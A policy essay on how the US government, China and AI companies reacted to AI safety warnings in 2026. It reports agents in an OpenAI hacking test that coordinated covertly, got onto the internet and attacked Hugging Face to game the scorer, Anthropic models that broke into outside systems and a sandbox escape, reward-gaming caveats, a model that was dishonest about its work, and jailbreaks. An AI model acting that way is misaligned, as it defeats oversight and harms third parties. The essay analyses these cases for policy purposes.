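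Some Chinese policy overlaps with Amodei's concerns. In the same month, China published a third edition of its AI safety framework, which covers autonomous agents, cyber risks and recursive self-improvement. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia University, told reporters that the two sides had "more common ground" than people might assume. *Qiushi*'s November warning about losing control of AI went further, but neither the warning nor the framework commits China to stopping if an American company finds that its own model is misaligned.

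China's government may also find it easier to stop its AI companies than to decide to stop them. Su thinks its central control over infrastructure and business could help it respond to an AI disaster. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace cautioned that neither the Chinese nor the American government seemed ready for a real loss of control. Chinese officials would also have economic reasons to keep going, since the government wants AI used throughout the economy and local authorities already offer AI companies money and cheaper rent.

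Chinese companies have given little sign that they would slow down if American companies paused. Zhang and DeepSeek's founder both want China to stop being a follower, and a pause would give their companies a chance to move ahead. Chip shortages might hold them back anyway. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

A related worry is that Chinese companies would be less careful if they took the lead. Anthropic reported in May that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of last year. It also cited an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This suggests that Chinese models are easier to misuse. It is much weaker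 evidence that they are likelier to pursue their own aims, which would matter most to a president deciding what to do about Agent-4.

Chinese developers would probably keep working through a short American pause, perhaps a little more slowly after the first few months. In a pause of a year or more, their dependence on American models would matter much more, but they would also be much more tempted to take the lead.

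### What American leaders expect China to do

American leaders will act on their own expectations, and most of them have assumed that China would not slow down. Sacks said in June that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes his conclusion that "every month counts". Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump gave the same reason for opposing a slowdown. They would probably see a six-week pause as losing a fifth of the lead, or more if they took the lead to be six months.

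Amodei makes the same assumption, although he wants to slow down. His rule that companies in democracies may slow by no more than their lead corresponds to the middle column of the table. But if China does not slow, a seven-month lead is too short for the extra year or two he wants for safety work. If following recovers half the gap, the United States could delay for a year and still be a month ahead, but a two-year delay would put it behind.

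This is one reason Amodei wants a longer lead first. Anthropic thinks tighter controls on chips and copying could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, and IFP thinks more than two years is possible in the best case. These controls would take time to work, so they would hardly help a president who had to respond to a warning within days. They could also persuade Beijing that American talk of safety was a cover for containment.

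Qian found that people expect China to have some other advantage, so better measurements might not change many minds. A common example is talent, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Some people also expect China's surveillance to give it better data. Qian replies that Chinese and American companies train mostly on the same internet, only about 1.1% of which is in Chinese, and that raw data matters less as companies rely more on specialised training.

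A short trial pause might not settle the disagreement, either. Suppose American developers stopped completely while Chinese ones continued at their old speed. Epoch measures the gap as the time since the best American model was no better than the current best Chinese one, so the measured gap would stay at about seven months until China had almost caught up, and then suddenly disappear. Leaders who wanted an earlier sign would have to watch the difference in the models' scores, which would start to shrink as soon as the next Chinese model came out.

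## What Washington has done when warned

In September 2026 the heads of three leading American AI companies said publicly that AI development should slow down so that safety work could catch up. President Trump answered the next day that the United States had to stay ahead of China. No president has come closer to the decision in *AI 2027*, but the executives wanted to slow the whole industry, and nobody asked Trump to stop a particular model.

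### The warning and the replies

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September, and Altman and Musk backed him the same day. They wanted some things that only governments could provide. Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). Altman wanted help with international coordination.

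On Sunday a reporter at Trump's golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked him whether the industry should slow down. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) quotes his reply that America was leading China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He added that guardrails were possible, but that "negative forces" were warning of "things that won't happen". Asked later that day whether he was minimising the risks, he said "I'm not downplaying" and predicted that AI would do far more good than harm. He did not soften his position further, and on the flight home he repeated his remark about winning.

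Trump was harsher on Monday. He said that AI needed no guardrail except a "strong and smart" president, and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres, according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026). The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was speaking at a conference. Garekar reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) that Trump called the fears "a hoax" and told the audience that robots would not take over the world.

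Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, told CNN on Sunday that there should be no moratorium because China would overtake the United States, and that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). But he also wanted some safety measures, and suggested that the companies and the government work them out together in one big meeting. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, was more receptive. He called Amodei's proposals "pretty sensible" and singled out the idea of giving independent observers access to the models, according to The Business Times' *‘Whoever wins AI wins’*.

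David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told the executives to go ahead. He wrote on X that he couldn't see what they saw in their laboratories, and that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, he supported their decision to be responsible. But he told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also accused them of a selfish motive, since their companies could face enormous legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

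### How much of the refusal was about China

Trump mentioned China in nearly every reply, but he gave other reasons too. One was that he did not believe the warning. Under the threshold rule, a leader who thinks the chance of catastrophe is close to zero carries on however near China is, so disbelief alone could explain his answer. He also expected AI and data centres to become a bigger source of growth than oil, gold or the internet, and wrote "Don't kill the Golden Goose!", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*. He would still have had that reason if China had no AI companies. Share prices had fallen that morning at the prospect of a slower build-out, which gave him a more immediate reason to reassure investors.

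Rivalry may still have contributed to the disbelief. Trump treated the warnings as a campaign that helped China, and a president who thinks this has a reason to distrust whoever brings the next warning. In the same post, Trump told "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware, which might deter a researcher from sending a memo to the White House.

Sacks's reply fits poorly with the idea that winning the race comes before everything. He had said in June that every month of the American lead counted. Someone who believed this should object to any slowdown at a leading company, even a voluntary one, but Sacks objected only to government rules. He may have been calling a bluff. He may also have reasoned that one company could stop without much harm to the country, because another would take the lead. Either way, if OpenBrain's chief executive feared his own model, he could hardly claim that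 this White House adviser had told him to keep using it.

His argument works less well for a joint slowdown. One company can hold back a model whenever it likes, but competitors that agree to hold back together may need the antitrust waiver that Amodei requested. So the executives may have needed permission for what they most wanted, which was to slow down without being overtaken by one another.

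Trump's refusal to slow the industry is also weak evidence of how he would treat one suspect model. Slowing every American company indefinitely would use up far more of America's lead over China than shelving one company's model for six weeks, so a president could refuse to slow the industry and still order a single model shelved. Trump's administration had already taken two models out of use that summer.

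### Two models switched off in June

On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had to disable both models for all its customers to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government's letter gave no details of the danger, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which uncovered a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find.

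Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) mentions earlier reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the Commerce Department about jailbreaks. Two weeks after the order, the department let around 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and to work with the government on protocols for later models, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. In June, OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

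Officials took two of the country's best models away from customers within hours, on evidence that the developer considered trivial. The warning was very weak by the standards of OpenBrain's committee. Rivalry with China did not prevent the order and may have encouraged it, since an export control is meant to keep technology from foreigners. Rivalry did appear among the objections. According to Lau and colleagues, policy experts warned that improvised orders like this one could undermine American leadership in AI.

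The danger in June was that people would misuse the models, a familiar kind of problem for a government, so officials didn't have to believe that a model had aims of its own. The order also did little to reduce the lead over China, because it let Anthropic's American employees keep using both models for research. If the government had sent OpenBrain the same letter about Agent-4, Agent-4 could have kept designing its successor for the company's American staff, while any foreign researchers on the safety team would have lost access to the model they were investigating.

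The choice of law partly explains this gap. Garekar notes that the administration had to use export controls because there is no federal law on AI safety. Export controls are better suited to stopping a Chinese customer from using a model than to stopping an American engineer from using it in an American data centre. A president who wanted to shelve a model like Agent-4 would need another legal power or the company's cooperation.

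### Talks with China

President Xi visited Washington less than two weeks after the executives' appeal. Before he arrived, Trump wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He believed China felt the same. Xi was more guarded and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

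Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced both in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed them for the Chinese side. The Greek news site InfoCom pointed out that the announcement left out when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it and what each government would have to disclose.

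These omissions matter for a case like Agent-4's. An AI attack on another country's hospitals would presumably count as an incident, but it is much less clear that a worrying probe result inside a private company would. An American president might also not want to tell Beijing about such a result, because he would be admitting that his country's best model was unreliable and perhaps encouraging China to speed up. Still, if leaders had only days to arrange a joint pause, a working channel would save them the time of setting one up.

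Four days after Xi left, Trump explained why he had not wanted to go further. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). "Why would I want to do anything?" OpenBrain's leaders ask the president almost the same question in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Aschenbrenner hopes that a longer lead would give the United States room to be careful, but Trump thought the country was already leading "by a lot" and took this as a reason to do less. He didn't believe in the danger, and might reason differently about his lead if he did.

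By November, Trump was saying a little more. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that after discussing AI with Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but didn't describe any. China's account repeated that AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

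The tone has changed, since in September Trump saw no reason to do anything. The change also makes David Sacks's objection that the two countries can't trust each other look less like settled policy. But a promise about military decisions would not cover Agent-4 while it was doing research for OpenBrain. Human control is also a weak test of misalignment, because OpenBrain's committee members all believe they are in control when they vote to continue. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reported in September that Trump and Xi also planned to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could specify what the guardrails would require.

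### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump brought the industry's leaders to the White House for the meeting Johnson had suggested. That morning he promised never to "stifle" the growth of AI. In the afternoon he announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement he had signed with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and several other technology companies attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

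Each company agreed to four layers of checks, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes from the document:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses them independently;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives everyone's reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

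Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It also names no common auditor and sets no standard testing method, so each company can choose its own, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did accept that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law later, and Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety.

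If OpenBrain had signed the accord, the safety team's memo would have had a better chance of reaching the company's directors without a leak. An outside evaluator might have confirmed the noise test. But the directors would have had to decide what counted as fixing the problem, and they could have accepted OpenBrain's quick fixes, because the warning signs did go away. None of the four layers requires a company to stop using a model, and all of them end at its own board. The story's Oversight Committee at least includes government employees, who have no shares in the company. Under the accord, officials might learn about the danger only if the directors chose to tell them.

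The accord does show that Trump will accept safety measures if they don't slow anyone down. In a crisis, this would make a partial response more likely than a pause. A president who had praised companies for policing themselves could easily approve more monitoring of Agent-4 and believe that he had acted on the warning.

### Bills that would bind the companies

Members of both parties have proposed stronger rules. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July, would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and undergo review by independent organisations. It grew out of a 269-page draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Lau and colleagues report that the draft included audits twice a year and fines of up to $1 million a day.

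Obernolte said in September that he hoped the Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing on the bill in November and that the House might vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 18 November, the law firm Crowell & Moring's survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still treated safety rules for the most advanced models as business for the next Congress. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December and will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

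The AI Kill Switch Act has the same deadline. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues report that it would require developers to be able to shut down the most powerful AI systems. This could be vital if a model had spread copies of itself or taken charge of its company's security, as Agent-4 has. But OpenBrain can still shut Agent-4 down when the committee votes. It does so in the slowdown ending, and in the race ending it leaves Agent-4 running because a majority of the committee doesn't want to shut it down.

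Other proposals differ in whether they would cover a model that a company used only internally. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would set up testing before deployment, so it would cover such a model only if deployment included internal use. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill that would pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence.

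Obernolte and Trahan's package might even weaken an existing protection. It would override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, and Trahan's office said that federal rules would replace the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report on catastrophic risks from using their models internally. If the federal rules omitted internal use, California would stop receiving those reports on models like OpenBrain's.

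### Selling chips to China

The government has let China buy chips it needs to catch up, which shows that Washington does not always put the race first. In 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a limited version of its best AI processors, in exchange for 15% of the revenue. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) describes the deal and the lobbying behind it, with chipmakers seeking more exports and Anthropic seeking fewer. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%.

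Approved purchases remained one of China's sources of computing power in 2026, but Congress may now restrict them. In late October a scandal broke over Huang's links to a former executive of a data centre company, whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The company had already been accused of helping China get restricted chips. Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties pushed to add stricter export controls to the year-end defence bill. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it directly.

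Scott Alexander noticed that some people cite China when they oppose safety rules and then support selling it chips. The president has done both, which is awkward. Using the invented values from earlier, suppose he rates a Chinese lead at 4 units of harm and a catastrophe at 10, and that chip sales raise the chance of such a lead by two percentage points. The expected harm from the sales is then 0.02 × 4, or 0.08 units, and he evidently thinks the revenue and better relations with Beijing outweigh it. A pause that raised the chance of a Chinese lead by the same amount would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.8 percentage points. He could refuse that pause only if he thought the model was almost certainly safe, the pause would barely help, or it had other drawbacks.

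But the people who approve the sales may not see them as a sacrifice. Huang argues that restrictions have not slowed China down. Sacks defines winning as the world running on American technology, and by that definition selling chips to China is part of the race. An official who defines winning this way isn't thinking about a rival getting superintelligence two months early, and might drop the policy at once if he started to. The sales are therefore better evidence of how Washington sees the race in ordinary times than of what it would do in a crisis.

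### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was more about control over a model than about its safety. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems.

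The courts have disagreed. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

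That argument could cause trouble in a crisis. A developer that finds signs of scheming in a model has to be able to change it, restrict it or withdraw it. If the government treats this ability as a threat, it may insist on running copies that the developer can't control, and those copies would stay in use after the developer had withdrawn its own. A company that saw what happened to Anthropic might also hesitate to tell the Pentagon that a model is unfit for a mission, for fear of losing its contracts.

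On the other hand, the government gave up one of the best American models during the race with China because it distrusted the supplier. It could do this without losing much, since OpenAI was willing to supply the Pentagon's classified network. Officials might be just as ready to drop a model because they distrusted the model itself, if a good substitute were available. OpenBrain's committee can fall back on Agent-3, but it is older and slower. The nearest American competitor's model might appeal more to the Pentagon than to OpenBrain's chief executive.

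Anthropic never told the Pentagon that Claude was scheming, so the case can't show how officials would react to such a warning. Trump did use the company's history against its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in September. He wrote that his administration had stopped Amodei from doing bad things and that Amodei was now "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'", according to Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'* A warning about a real model might get a similar reception if it came from a company the president disliked.

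### After the midterms

The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, said in September that Congress should act so that the country could slow the pace of development.

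Passing a law over Trump's objections would be difficult. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported on 4 December that sceptical Republicans might give them some help, but that the president still resisted anything that could hinder the industry. Democrats also disagree about who should be in charge, and some of the party's incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

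Congress can investigate without the president's agreement. From January its Democratic chairs will be able to issue subpoenas and call executives to testify, and several have promised to do so. This is closer to *AI 2027*, where Congress sends subpoenas after the leak and public pressure helps decide the vote in the slowdown ending. An executive who expected a hearing within weeks would find it harder to ignore a memo from his safety team, provided someone in Congress knew about the memo.

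Voters' anger about AI might not help much in a dispute over one model. Many object to data centres because of electricity bills, water and farmland, and shelving Agent-4 wouldn't fix any of those problems. Democrats have attacked the administration for being too soft on China. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the Nvidia scandal as proof that technology companies can't police themselves, and her party supports tighter chip controls. A Congress that wants more safety and less help for China could make a president more willing to stop a suspect model, but it could also punish him if a Chinese company took the lead while the model was switched off.

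## What AI companies have done when warned

An AI company is usually the first to see the evidence about its own model, and it can switch the model off without the president's approval. In 2026, several companies had to decide how much to switch off. OpenAI's case is the best documented because the company published a timeline of the warnings it received before and after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

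### The signs OpenAI missed

In July OpenAI ran a hacking test on several models, including a research model it never meant to release. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without internet access. METR found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

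METR did not examine how OpenAI handled the attack, so the account of the response is the company's own. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, staff had seen signs of trouble well before the attack:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test in which agents were passing messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
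- On 4 July the agents' activity crashed a shared internal service. The next day responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They took the service offline, fixed the flaws they knew about and let hacking tests resume on 7 July.

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and started breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, when agents attacking its own systems set off another alert, and linked it to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July. That was nine days after the break-in began, 23 days after the June alert and nearly eight weeks after the first sightings in May.

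The staff who let the test continue in June had seen the evidence, so their decision looks like an override, but they were on-call responders dealing with what seemed to be a security problem. Another team had noticed the messages in May, yet the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand their significance. The warning did not reach those leaders, much as the researcher's memo might not reach the president.

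Executives had still decided how closely to monitor the tests. When two employees complained that monitoring was poor, they were reportedly told that the models had to come out on time. That commercial reason would have applied even without a Chinese competitor.

The lost weeks may also have made the research model worse. OpenAI trained it while agents could pass messages and reach the internet. The company later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common as the run went on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that training had reinforced some complex forms of cheating, which may have made the model more likely to use similar tricks in the hacking test. A company that ignores an early warning may therefore have a more misaligned model by the time of the next warning.

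### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI acted quickly once it had made the connection. It stopped the hacking test on 20 July and cut most of the research environment's links to the internet. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the model most responsible, along with models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed.

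This pause is the closest real parallel to shelving Agent-4. OpenAI gave up little by it, because only a few employees used the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which paying customers were using, had also taken part in the attack, but OpenAI kept it on sale. The company's technical argument for treating the two models differently was its finding that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Still, OpenAI has not yet had to give up a model that was earning money or doing much of its research.

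News reports also described a two-week halt in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, confirms the length but shows that the halt covered only part of the company's work. For two weeks the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. It also suspended many research tasks that involved running code, then restarted them one at a time as it moved them to safer systems. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI wrote elsewhere that the pause "did not halt all research".

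Misalignment was only one reason for OpenAI's August slowdown. The company also had early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. A model that good at hacking is dangerous even if it does exactly what its owner wants, so the slowdown doesn't show how OpenAI would have responded to misalignment alone.

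The most important change may be that when OpenAI's monitors raise their most severe kind of alert, responders now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. OpenBrain's committee instead uses inconclusive evidence as its main argument for carrying on. If OpenAI had applied the rule in June and rated the alert as severe, staff would probably have had to stop the test, because the alert was real.

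OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models being watched. If doubling computing power adds about 3.25 months of lead, as estimated earlier, even a 20% increase in the computing power needed for all American AI would shorten the lead by less than a month (log₂ 1.2 × 3.25 ≈ 0.85), and the actual increase applies to much less computing than that. The rule about doubt could be harder to keep if false alarms often interrupted important work.

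Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause and argued that pacing means taking as long as it takes to meet a reasonable safety standard. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) expressed less confidence that OpenAI or Anthropic would take enough time, partly because of market pressure.

### Anthropic's summer, and its spring

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. After reviewing 141,000 runs, it announced on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Mythos 5's attack on a software project during the British test became public a few days later.

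Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. For several weeks it also stopped using its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported on 31 August that most of this training had resumed, though some environments still awaited human review. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) described Anthropic as the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) said of the two companies that "neither is stopping".

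Anthropic's response was also partial. Like OpenAI, the company kept its valuable model in use. Selected partners still had access to Mythos 5 without the usual safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic was still writing the practices they should follow.

Anthropic's actions before the incidents are in some ways more revealing, because nobody outside the company was watching. In February it noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive caveats to win a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, because flawed environments were arriving faster than its staff could vet them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments.

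The checks sometimes failed because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings about an environment as false alarms, so models kept training on it. To learn what could happen without such checks, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. Anthropic's production models did not go nearly as far.

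The February and April decisions suggest that a company will act on warning signs without a scandal if the sacrifice is small enough. Losing three days of training would not have changed Anthropic's place in any race. However, the evidence comes only from Anthropic, and a company is more likely to publish the warnings it heeded than those it dismissed.

### The model OpenAI decided not to release

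In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The incident was much smaller than the one OpenAI had let pass in June. The company later said it had also paused evaluation, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

About a week later, on 28 September, it cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

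OpenAI had evidence that a particular model was misaligned, and it cancelled its release. Mowshowitz thought the decision left Anthropic ahead at the top of the market, so OpenAI was evidently willing to lose some ground to its closest American competitor.

But the decision was easier than OpenBrain's. Altman called it part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A model that misleads customers is a poor product, so the company had both safety and commercial reasons to withhold it. OpenBrain would have no such commercial reason to withhold Agent-4, which does superb work.

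This was a partial response, because OpenAI also planned to train the same underlying model further and build later versions from it. GPT-6.2 Astra was on the market by November. The extra training may have made the model more honest, or better at appearing honest.

### Calls to slow down together

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that their employers believed they might be close to automating AI research. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown.

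Senior staff also signed the letter. Willison (2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the 1,324 signatories. A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, perhaps because they feared for their jobs. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Endorsing it required little of them, because it asked Washington to make a slowdown possible and did not ask either company to start one alone.

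In his September essay, Amodei wrote that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thought researchers could learn a great deal from the models' failures if they had time. He also argued that every company should behave as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

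Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei said that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without sacrificing either "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He was thus concerned about competition both among American companies and with China, and the competition among American companies was what made an agreement between them necessary. Trump rejected a slowdown the next day, and Anthropic acted alone two months later.

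### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of building a new model, from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* quotes him as saying the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents". He also said it was not due to a credible concern that one had occurred.

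If so, Anthropic was pacing its work rather than responding to a warning about a particular model. The delay shows that a company will give up some time without an emergency, but it is weaker evidence of how the company would respond to a memo like the one on Agent-4. An emergency would strengthen the reasons to stop, but it might also strengthen the reasons to keep using the model.

Much of Anthropic's other work continued. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, improving its training data and using Claude to help write more secure software. It had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and had set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal.

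Amodei announced three other limits. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed full internal deployment of one of them. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. The last two limits matter most for a case like Agent-4's because they restrict internal use.

Anthropic's wait is only 14 days, though, and Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90. He said the company might lengthen it later. OpenBrain has Agent-4 running by September 2027, and its safety team is still assembling evidence in October, so a 14-day wait would probably have ended before anyone raised the alarm.

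Anthropic's six-week delay matters more in competition with American companies than with Chinese ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial when American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also reports his estimate that Chinese models are six to 12 months behind most of the time. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, and 12–23% of a lead of six to 12 months over China.

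Less than two weeks after its first day on the stock market, Anthropic announced that it was postponing launches, which Amodei described as "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company's shares rose 15.9% that day. Other news may have moved them, but investors at least did not sell off the stock over a six-week delay.

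In the same essay, Amodei defended staying near the front of the race. He thinks a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, for instance because they compete for the same recruits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that this means racing to superintelligence in order to improve how others race. He also pointed out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still have some of that influence. This weakens one of Anthropic's reasons for not pausing longer, which is unrelated to China.

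### What the other companies did meanwhile

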